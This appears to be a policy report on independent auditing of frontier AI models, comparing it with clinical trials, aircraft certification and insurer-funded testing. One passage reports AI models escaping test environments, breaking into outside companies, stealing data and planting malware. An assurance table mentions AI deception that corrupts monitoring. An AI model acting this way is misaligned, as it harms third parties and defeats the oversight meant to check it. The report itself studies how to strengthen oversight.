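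Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models, and that no single institution should hold too much power over AI. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes that points towards a larger public role where risks are high. A government could satisfy both arguments by appointing private auditors itself, rather than letting developers choose them, as usually happens now.

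### Tools that many evaluators can reuse

The AI Security Institute released Inspect, its free testing software, in May 2024. A test written in Inspect has three main parts:

- a dataset of tasks, often with the correct answers
- a solver, which puts each task to the model and can give the model tools to work with
- a scorer, which grades the result.

Evaluators that use the same public testing software can switch to another developer's model by changing a setting, and can keep their datasets private. Sharing the software saves a lot of engineering and removes some accidental differences between tests. A bug in a popular scorer would distort many evaluators' results at once, but any of them could find it because the code is public.

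MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds benchmarks, gives AI developers a common safety test. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, checks how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. Developers can prepare with a practice set, but MLCommons bases the official grade on prompts it keeps hidden.

The grades run from poor to excellent and are mostly based on comparison with a reference system. If the reference system gives unsafe responses to 4% of the prompts, a chatbot with a rate above 12% is graded poor, between 6% and 12% fair, between 2% and 6% good, and below 2% very good. An excellent grade requires a rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference system's rate.

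AILuminate is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers. It is much less useful for judging the worst harm a model could cause, because it counts unsafe responses but doesn't measure how much they would help a skilled attacker. A developer could get an excellent grade and still need the most expensive tests, which cover hacking and biology.

### What different levels of audit can establish

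Evaluators usually examine a model, but the danger may lie elsewhere in the company. An evaluator might correctly find that a developer's main chatbot is well protected while the company's researchers use a more capable model with no filters. Or the developer might relax a filter a week after the test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part.

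One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Here, an audit means checking a developer's safety claims and practices using non-public information.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests of this system found no evidence of a given danger | Abilities that need expert prompting; anything the company hid |
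| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box, internal records and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box, with authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
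| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can carry out a serious cyberattack. At AAL-1, an auditor could spend three weeks testing one model and report finding no such ability, but would largely have to accept the company's word about everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model it examined was the one customers were using, but it could still miss a model that nobody had mentioned.

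An AAL-3 auditor would look for that model by accounting for the company's computing power. If its chips could do 100 units of work in three months and the declared training, research and customer use came to 70, the auditor would want an explanation for the other 30. At AAL-4 the auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the chips or the records.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year with enough investment, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. They acknowledge that these dates and the costs in the table are rough guesses.

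If the guesses are about right, an AAL-1 audit would cost less than a third as much as Active Site's $1.9 million laboratory trial. An auditor on that budget could not run such a trial for each client. It would have to rely on cheaper tests, or on a trial that several developers shared.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave could protect the secrets of both the evaluator and the developer during a test. It is an area of computer hardware that keeps data encrypted while a program uses it, so that even the computer's operator should not be able to read it. A test would work roughly like this:

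1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the test program and agree on what it may reveal.
2. The chip issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that it is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends its encrypted model and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the partners have used only small systems not in commercial use. The pilot makes the idea credible, but it does not show that the method would work at reasonable cost for a model spread across many chips.

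The enclave is a broker with no staff who could leak the secrets, though both parties have to trust the chip's design. They also need to check that the developer submitted the right model. The program could release a digital fingerprint of the submitted model, which an auditor would compare with the fingerprint of the model customers use.

Enclaves work best for fixed sets of questions. An expert looking for ways around a model's safeguards needs to read each answer before choosing the next question, so much more information has to leave the enclave. Encryption also does not correct flaws in a test's design.

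### When a contractor makes a mistake

When several developers use the same evaluator, its mistakes can affect all of them. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*.

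The contractor made the first mistake, but Anthropic did not notice it for months, despite having the records that revealed it. This is a familiar problem when two parties share responsibility for safety. The developer may assume that the contractor has checked the environment, while the contractor assumes that the developer is watching its model.

Freedman and Hadfield do not name the contractor or describe the cause of a later incident they mention at Meta, so it is unclear from their account whether the companies shared a supplier. Either way, OpenAI's case differed from Anthropic's because OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to contain them.

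Sharing a test environment can make an error less likely, but any error then affects every developer who uses it. If five developers each build their own environment, and each has an independent 10% chance of leaving it open to the internet, there is a 41% chance that at least one does so and a one in 100,000 chance that all five do. If they all use one contractor's environment with the same 10% chance of error, the chance that any of them is affected falls to 10%, but the chance that all five are affected rises to 10%.

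The average number of developers affected is 0.5 either way. A specialist contractor may well make fewer mistakes than five separate teams, and it can repair the environment for everyone at once. However, it must be free to warn its other clients, and a strict confidentiality agreement with the first client could prevent that. Developers should write a duty to warn into these contracts and have somebody other than the contractor check that each environment is isolated before a test begins.

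### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has standing access to a developer's staff and systems, similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there are doubts about the science of testing and the field's independence.

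Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, instead of having access to it for only a week before launch. They could also notice problems nobody had asked them to look for, such as a test environment with an open connection. But an evaluator who works beside a team for a year may begin to share its assumptions and find it awkward to write a report that delays its product.

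Evaluators are harder to share than tests, because an evaluator who has spent a year inside Anthropic knows a lot that OpenAI would like to know. One solution comes from company mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential information but take no part in decisions for which it would give them an unfair advantage. An evaluation organisation could keep a separate team at each developer and let the teams exchange test methods but not commercial secrets.

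The access would resemble AAL-3, but Brundage and colleagues say that funding at that level must come from outside the audited company. If Anthropic paid its embedded evaluators directly, they could have excellent access and still not be independent enough.

### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 gave outside auditors a formal role at six companies. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called the voluntary agreement "morally binding". Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the agreement's steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

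The Accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or test method, though the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor with a different method, and nobody could reliably compare the results.

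Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. Besides the external auditor, each company is to have an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026. CNA reports that by 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim" to have held board committee meetings.

The companies can meet the first deadline with a plan, before any of the new controls work. In the White House statement, as quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), they agree to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by 31 December. The article, from a Russian state outlet, quotes more of the statement than other reports do.

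The dates are also in an awkward order. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee met, enough time for a short AAL-1 audit but not an AAL-2 audit. It might have no agreed minimum standards to audit against for most of that month, because those are also due on 31 January. The first committees will probably hear about the auditor's plans or a quick test of one model.

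Based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues, six AAL-1 audits would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million in total. The cost should not be an obstacle, but finding enough independent experts for all six at the same time will be harder.

### Laws that create demand for audits

Because the Accord is voluntary, a lasting supply of auditors may depend on legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Brundage and colleagues compare the two laws and find that both fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

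The European Union's code of practice goes further. Developers that sign it must obtain independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is understandable, but it reduces demand for evaluations when new evaluators need customers.

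In the United States, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield support the bill because they expect it to create a market that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Freedman is not neutral, since he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification.

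A larger market would not by itself make auditors strict, particularly if developers could choose among them. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless work. If developers could hire only accredited auditors, an auditor that was lenient to please one client would risk losing all its clients.

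## Testing in-house or by contractors: drugs and aircraft

An AI developer can test its systems with its own staff or hire an outside evaluator. Economists call this choice a make-or-buy decision, and they call bringing a stage of work in-house vertical integration. Drug companies buy much of their routine testing from contractors. Aircraft manufacturers mostly test their own designs, and in the United States some of their employees also check the results on the government's behalf.

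### Why a firm makes or buys

In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when they could buy everything they need on the market. He answered that buying has extra costs, such as finding a supplier, negotiating a price and checking the work. A firm does a task itself when that is cheaper than buying it with those costs included.

Oliver Williamson later explained that contracts become especially expensive when a supplier has to invest in something that only one customer can use. For example, an evaluator might spend $2 million on a test environment built around one developer's internal software, which would be worth $3 million to that developer and nothing to anyone else. Once the evaluator has spent the money, the developer can renegotiate the price. If the two split the $3 million evenly, the evaluator gets $1.5 million and loses $500,000.

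An evaluator that expects this won't build the environment, even though it would be worth $1 million more than it cost. The developer could avoid the problem by hiring engineers to build the environment in-house. A contract that fixed the price in advance would also work, but only if it described the environment well enough for a court to tell whether the evaluator had delivered it. Such a description is hard to write while the model is still changing.

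Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart added in 1986 that no contract covers everything, and that whoever owns an asset decides what the contract leaves open. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test one model, and the contract does not mention the next. If the developer owns the test environment, it can rerun the tests without the evaluator, so the evaluator has little reason to improve them. If the evaluator owns it, the evaluator can demand a new fee, so the developer has less reason to adapt its own systems to the tests. Vertical integration strengthens one side's incentives and weakens the other's, so ownership should go to the side whose effort matters more.

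These theories concern two parties who both want a good deal. Safety testing also affects people outside the contract, who may never learn of an unwelcome result if the developer owns the records.

### How drug companies divide up a clinical trial

Before a company can sell a new drug, regulators want evidence from trials on people. The company that runs a trial, known as the sponsor, usually designs and pays for it. Doctors called investigators recruit and treat the patients. Clinical monitors check the forms the investigators send in against the patients' medical records.

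Since the mid-1980s, sponsors have hired contract research organisations (CROs) to do much of the monitoring and data management. Sponsors decide trial by trial whether to hire a CRO, and can keep some jobs in-house while hiring out others in the same trial. *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (Azoulay, 2004) cites an estimate that by 2001 CROs received up to a fifth of all spending on clinical development, or slightly less than $7 billion.

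Under the current international guideline, sponsors that contract out trial work remain ultimately responsible for the conduct of the trial, the participants' safety and the integrity of the data, as UCSF's *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes* (2026) explains. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final version in September 2025 (Galio, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, 2026). Azoulay points out that accounting firms can be liable for the accuracy of their audits, whereas hiring a CRO does not shield the sponsor from blame.

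Most of the information goes to the sponsor. Under the guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), investigators should report serious medical problems to the sponsor immediately and let both the sponsor and regulators examine their work. The doctors who treat the patients may never see the combined data.

Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, checked who handled the data in 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol, which the journal required authors to submit. The sponsor or a contract research organisation (CRO) stored the data in 44 trials, and academic authors did so in one. The sponsor or a CRO analysed the data without academics in 40 trials. Academics analysed the data independently in two trials, and the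 sponsor had paid them in both.

In 40 trials the sponsor could see results while they were still coming in, and in at least 24 of those it could stop the trial early for a wide range of reasons or without restriction. A sponsor that can do both could stop a trial when its drug happens to be ahead. Lundh and colleagues do not treat contract research organisations as independent either, because one that disappoints its clients may go out of business.

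### Which trials firms keep

Some of a clinical monitor's work, such as checking forms, is easy to describe in a contract, but some of it is hard to specify in advance. Azoulay describes a company whose trial of a drug for pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous lung condition, was recruiting patients too slowly. Its monitors noticed that private clinics lagged far behind academic hospitals. Patients needed a lung biopsy to qualify, and the private clinics had to send the samples away and wait days for results. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialised X-ray, and recruitment improved.

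Nobody could have written that discovery into a contract. This matters for pay because, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991, if a firm strongly rewards the part of a job it can measure, workers neglect the rest. For example, a monitor might earn a $50 bonus for an hour of checking forms and nothing for an hour of investigating a puzzling delay. The monitor would then check forms, even if the hour of investigation were worth $200 to the sponsor on average.

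Azoulay interviewed staff at six drug and biotechnology companies and seven contract research organisations (CROs). Azoulay found that CROs moved trial monitors between clients and promoted them largely on speed and accuracy, while drug companies kept a monitor on one drug and relied more on managers' judgement in awarding bonuses and promotions. One manager said of CROs, "Anything beyond the contract you do not get." Clients also complained that CROs promised experienced teams and sent beginners. A contract could not prevent this, because a court could not tell whether an experienced employee had resigned or the CRO had moved them to another client.

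Azoulay predicted that companies would hire out routine trials and keep in-house the ones from which they had most to learn. He tested this with records of 6,826 trials of 1,039 experimental drugs, sponsored by 53 firms between 1995 and 1999. The records showed whether a contract research organisation took part, but not how much the sponsor hoped to learn, so he used the share of a trial's sites that were academic medical centres as a stand-in. Academic doctors build careers on new findings, so a sponsor that wants new ideas has reason to choose them. Commercial clinics have more reason to concentrate on keeping careful records.

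On average, academic centres made up 65% of the sites in trials that firms ran in-house and 45% in trials they outsourced. Firms with a more scientific culture might both prefer academics and distrust CROs, so Azoulay also compared trials within the same firm, then trials of the same drug, and found the same pattern. Within firms, raising the academic share from its average of about 61% to 100% cut the chance of outsourcing from 17.3% to 14.0%.

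Cancer drugs provide a more direct check. Most drugs are first tested in healthy volunteers, and early trials range from routine to highly uncertain. Cancer drugs are often too toxic to test in healthy volunteers, so their earliest trials are usually the first in any human. Firms hired contract research organisations (CROs) for about 9% of these cancer trials, compared with 26% of other early trials.

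The effect is modest and the stand-in measure is indirect. The records also omit trials in which the CRO recruited the investigators itself. Azoulay thinks those trials were more routine, so including them would probably have strengthened the result. More importantly, he measured what firms chose and did not test whether their choices led to better drugs or fewer missed dangers.

The same division would make sense for AI testing. A contractor can run a fixed set of questions and show that it ran them all. An expert who probes a model for unlisted dangers does work more like the monitor's, and a contract that pays for each completed test would discourage that work. A developer would also struggle to specify which of an evaluator's few experts should do it.

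But drug companies do not hire CROs to make their results more believable. An FDA official told Azoulay that regulators saw no conflict of interest when sponsors monitored their own trials. FDA reviewers generally did not know whether a sponsor had used a CRO. AI developers often want outside testers partly for credibility, but using a contractor did not add credibility in the drug industry.

### Whether sponsored trials favour the sponsor

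Sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor's product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, covers 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked well and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked well, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

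The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so ordinary carelessness did not explain the difference. But a comparison like this can't show whether sponsorship biases results. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, or compare them with weak alternatives.

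Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by studying antidepressants and antipsychotics that several parties had tested against the same alternatives. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

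Across the drugs in the study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial: its measured advantage rose from 0.35 to 0.52 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary between treatments. The chance that it came out best in its trial rose from 39% to 67%. Sponsored and unsponsored trials were similar in length, dosage and types of patient, so the companies had not obviously rigged the designs.

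Most of the difference came from which trials were published. For example, a company might run ten honest trials comparing its drug with an equally good one, and five might favour its drug by chance. If the company publishes those five and only one of the others, its drug wins 83% of the published trials, even though the company has not falsified anything. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, the advantage of sponsorship shrank.

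Her comparison is stronger evidence of bias than the review, though it covers only psychiatric drugs, and sponsors may have influenced parts of the design that she could not observe. It suggests that checking each in-house test for errors may not be enough to make the tests trustworthy, because an AI developer could run ten sound evaluations and publish only the six most reassuring.

### Registration, monitoring boards and regulators

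Registration makes missing trials visible. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to require advance registration of any trial they published. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller afterwards, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other rules and attitudes were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause.

AI developers could cheaply copy the registration of drug trials. A developer would register each test before running it, along with the computing budget and the score that would count as dangerous, but would not have to reveal the questions. If it registered five tests and published the results of only two, anyone could ask about the other three. Registration would not help if the developer ran the tests privately first and registered only those it expected to pass.

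Many trials also have a data monitoring board, a group of experts who review the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it if patients are being harmed. The sponsor and the doctors therefore don't need to see early results. This only works if the board's members are independent, and in two of the *Lancet* trials the sponsor had a seat on the board and could see the results.

Regulators provide the strongest check. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describe drug regulation as combining a required minimum of experiments with a possible government veto. Oostrom reports that the FDA recommends three to five controlled trials for an antidepressant. The FDA can ask for data on individual patients and repeat the company's analysis, so it doesn't have to rely on the published account. This probably explains why the FDA official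 worried so little about who did the monitoring.

Doctors and outside researchers still see much less than the regulator. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 influential trials. The full protocol was available for 82% of them, but the data were already open to others for only 2.7%. Among the 303 trials funded only by industry, the protocol was available for 92% and the data for one trial.

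Of the 409 trials with any industry funding, 89% reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. That figure exaggerates the bias, because the sample consists of heavily cited trials and successful treatments attract more citations. The figures on access are more useful, and show that sponsors have become fairly open about their plans but not their data. AI developers might well do the same if rules required them to share only their plans.

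### Aircraft makers that check their own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new airliner's design before American airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer does most of the tests and calculations, and the FAA decides whether they show that the design meets its rules. Since 1950, the law has let the agency delegate some of those decisions to private individuals, many of whom work for the manufacturer. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that such delegates carried out more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities.

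The main argument for delegation is expertise. The engineers who designed a flight control system understand it better than a government inspector who first sees it months later, and a manufacturer can pay salaries that the FAA can't match. Delegation also keeps designs from queuing at the agency. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

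At first the FAA chose individual engineers, who dealt directly with the agency. In 2005 it introduced a system that let it authorise a whole company unit, and the company selected and managed the unit's members. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and about 45 FAA employees oversaw them.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically in those conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

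Investigators found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without making sure that the FAA understood the change. The first version could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final version by up to 2.5 degrees. A panel of ten aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

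In September 2020, the transportation committee of the House of Representatives published a longer investigation. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found that at least four Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this and did not tell the FAA.

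Those employees had a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the delegates who replied perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so leaving the decisions to government employees was not a complete safeguard either.

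Delegation has failed in some cases, but US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, flying aircraft that the FAA had certified with much of the work delegated. Although pilot training and better maintenance also contributed, this record would be unlikely if delegated checks were generally worthless.

Under vertical integration, the testers know the product, and Boeing had the crucial simulator result for the 737 MAX six years before the first crash. But outsiders cannot trust a favourable report from an in-house tester, because they do not know what the company has left out. Hiring more or better engineers at Boeing would not have solved that problem.

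### Reforms after the 737 MAX

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tried to get more information to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve the people a manufacturer selects for delegated work and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with the delegated work can face penalties. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

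The reforms have not fully removed the pressure on employees. An expert panel that the law set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. In 2019, the FAA also took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it did not let Boeing resume part of that work until September 2025.

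AI developers' safety teams have the same advantage of knowing the product, but they usually lack even the formal duty to a regulator that Boeing's delegates had. An evaluator who worked inside the developer but was employed by someone else would be better placed than a Boeing delegate to report bad news. The evaluator would still need a right to see results like those from the 2012 simulator session, since the FAA's problem was largely that it did not know what to ask for.

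### AI developers that buy evaluation firms

Some AI developers have brought evaluation companies or their staff in-house. In 2025, OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, and Anthropic hired most of the team behind Humanloop. Both start-ups made tools for companies to evaluate AI software. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI products for weaknesses such as leaking data, misusing tools or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

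OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI systems as workers. OpenAI said that more than 25% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, trusted Promptfoo's tools. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives a much lower figure of just over 30 companies, along with more than 125,000 developers. The two company figures may cover different kinds of use.

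The purchase makes sense in Williamson's terms. Promptfoo's engineers can tailor their tests closely to Frontier without worrying that OpenAI will later push down the price, and they can learn about planned changes before customers see them. Developers who use Frontier could therefore find weaknesses earlier.

However, customers also use the software to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. Promptfoo advertises side-by-side tests of models from several companies, including Anthropic, so OpenAI would own a tool that could influence which models customers buy. Promptfoo's core software is open source, so anyone can inspect it for bias or continue an independent version, and OpenAI promised to keep developing it. Users would have less protection if the best new tests appeared only inside Frontier.

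These deals involve tools for business software. The loss would be greater if a developer bought one of the specialised evaluators that test for biological weapons or deception. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that dangerous AI is easier to slow down when different companies control different stages of its production, such as chips, data and training, because any one of them can make further progress harder. An independent evaluator could have a similar effect by refusing to approve a model.

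That argument depends on AI Impacts' assumption that there is a single company at each stage. But a developer that disliked one evaluator's answer could often hire another, or release its model without outside approval. An evaluator's independence would matter most where a law or an insurer required its approval. Even without such a requirement, an evaluator bought by one developer would probably lose its work for the others, since few would give a competitor's subsidiary access to an unreleased model.

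## Laboratories funded by insurers: electrical goods and cars

An evaluator that depends on AI developers for its income has a reason to please them. Insurers could fund it instead. A fire insurer pays when a faulty lamp burns down a house, so it wants to know which lamps are faulty and gains nothing from a flattering report. American insurers set up laboratories to test electrical goods and to crash-test cars. Insurers still fund the crash tests, but the electrical laboratory came to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose goods it tests.

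### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer from Boston, went to Chicago to inspect wiring for fire insurers at the World's Fair. The next year he opened a small laboratory in the city with money from local insurers' associations. The insurers' national body later backed it, and in 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

UL introduced a label for approved products in 1906. Within about ten years, fees from manufacturers covered UL's costs, and the insurers could stop subsidising it. They gave up little, because they could still refuse to insure a building with unapproved wiring. City inspectors and shops also came to expect the label, so manufacturers had good reason to pay for it.

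To earn the label, a manufacturer sends samples to UL, which tests them against a published standard. UL's inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that the goods on the production line match the samples. Otherwise a manufacturer could submit a carefully built sample and sell a cheaper version. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a developer changes a model after the evaluation.

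Since 1988 the US workplace safety regulator has recognised laboratories that compete with UL, so manufacturers can shop around. In 2012 UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company, which listed on the stock market in 2024. The company's reputation is worth far more than any single client's fees, so it has a strong reason to be honest, but nearly all its clients want their products to pass.

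### From boiler owners to TÜV

Germany's TÜV inspection companies were started by owners of dangerous equipment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces them to a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because the association insured the boilers it inspected, it would have to pay for damage caused by defects it missed, which gave it a financial reason to inspect carefully.

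The German states later accepted such associations' inspections in place of their own, and the associations moved on to lifts, cars and medical devices. Their successors now sell many of these services without insuring anything. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of one of them, TÜV SÜD, certified that a dam holding back mining waste at Brumadinho was stable. The mining company Vale, which owned the dam, paid for the work. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. One disaster can't show that the method of payment caused the error, but an association that also insured the dam would have had more to lose if it collapsed.

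### What a certifier paid by the seller will reveal

In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled how much a certifier paid by sellers would choose to reveal. The certifier never lies. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and each seller, who knows the quality of their own product, decides whether to pay. Lizzeri found that a certifier without competitors may earn the most by revealing almost nothing.

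Suppose that products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, sellers of poor products don't seek certification. Its most profitable fee is $25, which half the sellers pay, so it earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market.

Now suppose the certifier publishes only the names of the sellers who paid, and charges just under $50. If buyers assume that any seller without a certificate has a worthless product, every seller pays the fee. Certified products are then worth $50 on average, and buyers pay that much for each. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, yet the certifier earns about four times as much as it would by publishing everything.

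If some products are worse than useless, the certifier screens those out and reveals only that the rest meet a minimum standard. UL's label works in much the same way. It shows that a toaster passed, but not whether it is safer than other toasters that passed. Another, more innocent explanation for this kind of label is that building inspectors need a yes-or-no answer.

Competition between certifiers can fix the problem in Lizzeri's model, because the seller of an excellent product prefers a certifier that publishes more. But it can make the problem worse if sellers try several certifiers and hide the bad results. AI developers hire their evaluators voluntarily and often control what the evaluators publish, so more evaluators would not necessarily mean more information.

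### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. The plants used to choose and pay the auditors. Esther Duflo and three co-authors worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

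The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For 233 plants, chosen at random, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, instead of letting the plants pick their own. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. The other 240 plants carried on as before.

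Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put 59% above it. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them.

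Plants in the treated group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator could fine or close a plant once it had an accurate reading, which gave them a reason to pollute less.

This is the best evidence in this area that payment changes what auditors report, because the plants under the new system were chosen at random. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeat measurements or the better pay. Koivula and Tlaie want a pooled fund to choose and pay AI assessors in a similar way. Checking whether an assessor probed an AI model hard enough is not yet as simple as having a second technician repeat a chimney reading.

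### Who pays for American crash tests

Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. At first it funded other road safety groups. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the institute became a research organisation in 1969 under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. It opened its crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992 and published its first crash ratings in 1995.

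Insurers and their associations fund IIHS entirely. According to its *Membership* page, it has more than 100 member companies, which together collect 94% of premiums for private car liability insurance in the United States. Insurers that refuse to join still benefit from safer cars, but this free riding hardly matters because members make up so much of the market.

Insurers also have the data to find out what causes their losses. The institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, gathers claims from insurers that hold more than 85% of the private market. Its data showed that cars with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, had 15% to 17% lower collision losses. The federal government now requires the technology in new cars.

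The insurers' interest is still narrower than the public's. The US government valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024, far more than a typical car insurance policy pays out. Insurers that considered only their own claims would therefore fund less testing than society needs.

### How the institute gets its cars

IIHS's *About our tests* explains that the institute buys cars for its own crash tests from dealers, as an ordinary customer would. This prevents a carmaker from sending it a specially strengthened car. A carmaker that wants a test outside the normal schedule reimburses IIHS for the price of the car. IIHS usually picks a typically equipped version, and its *Test Vehicle Selection* (2021) describes using counts of insurance policies to find the most popular body style.

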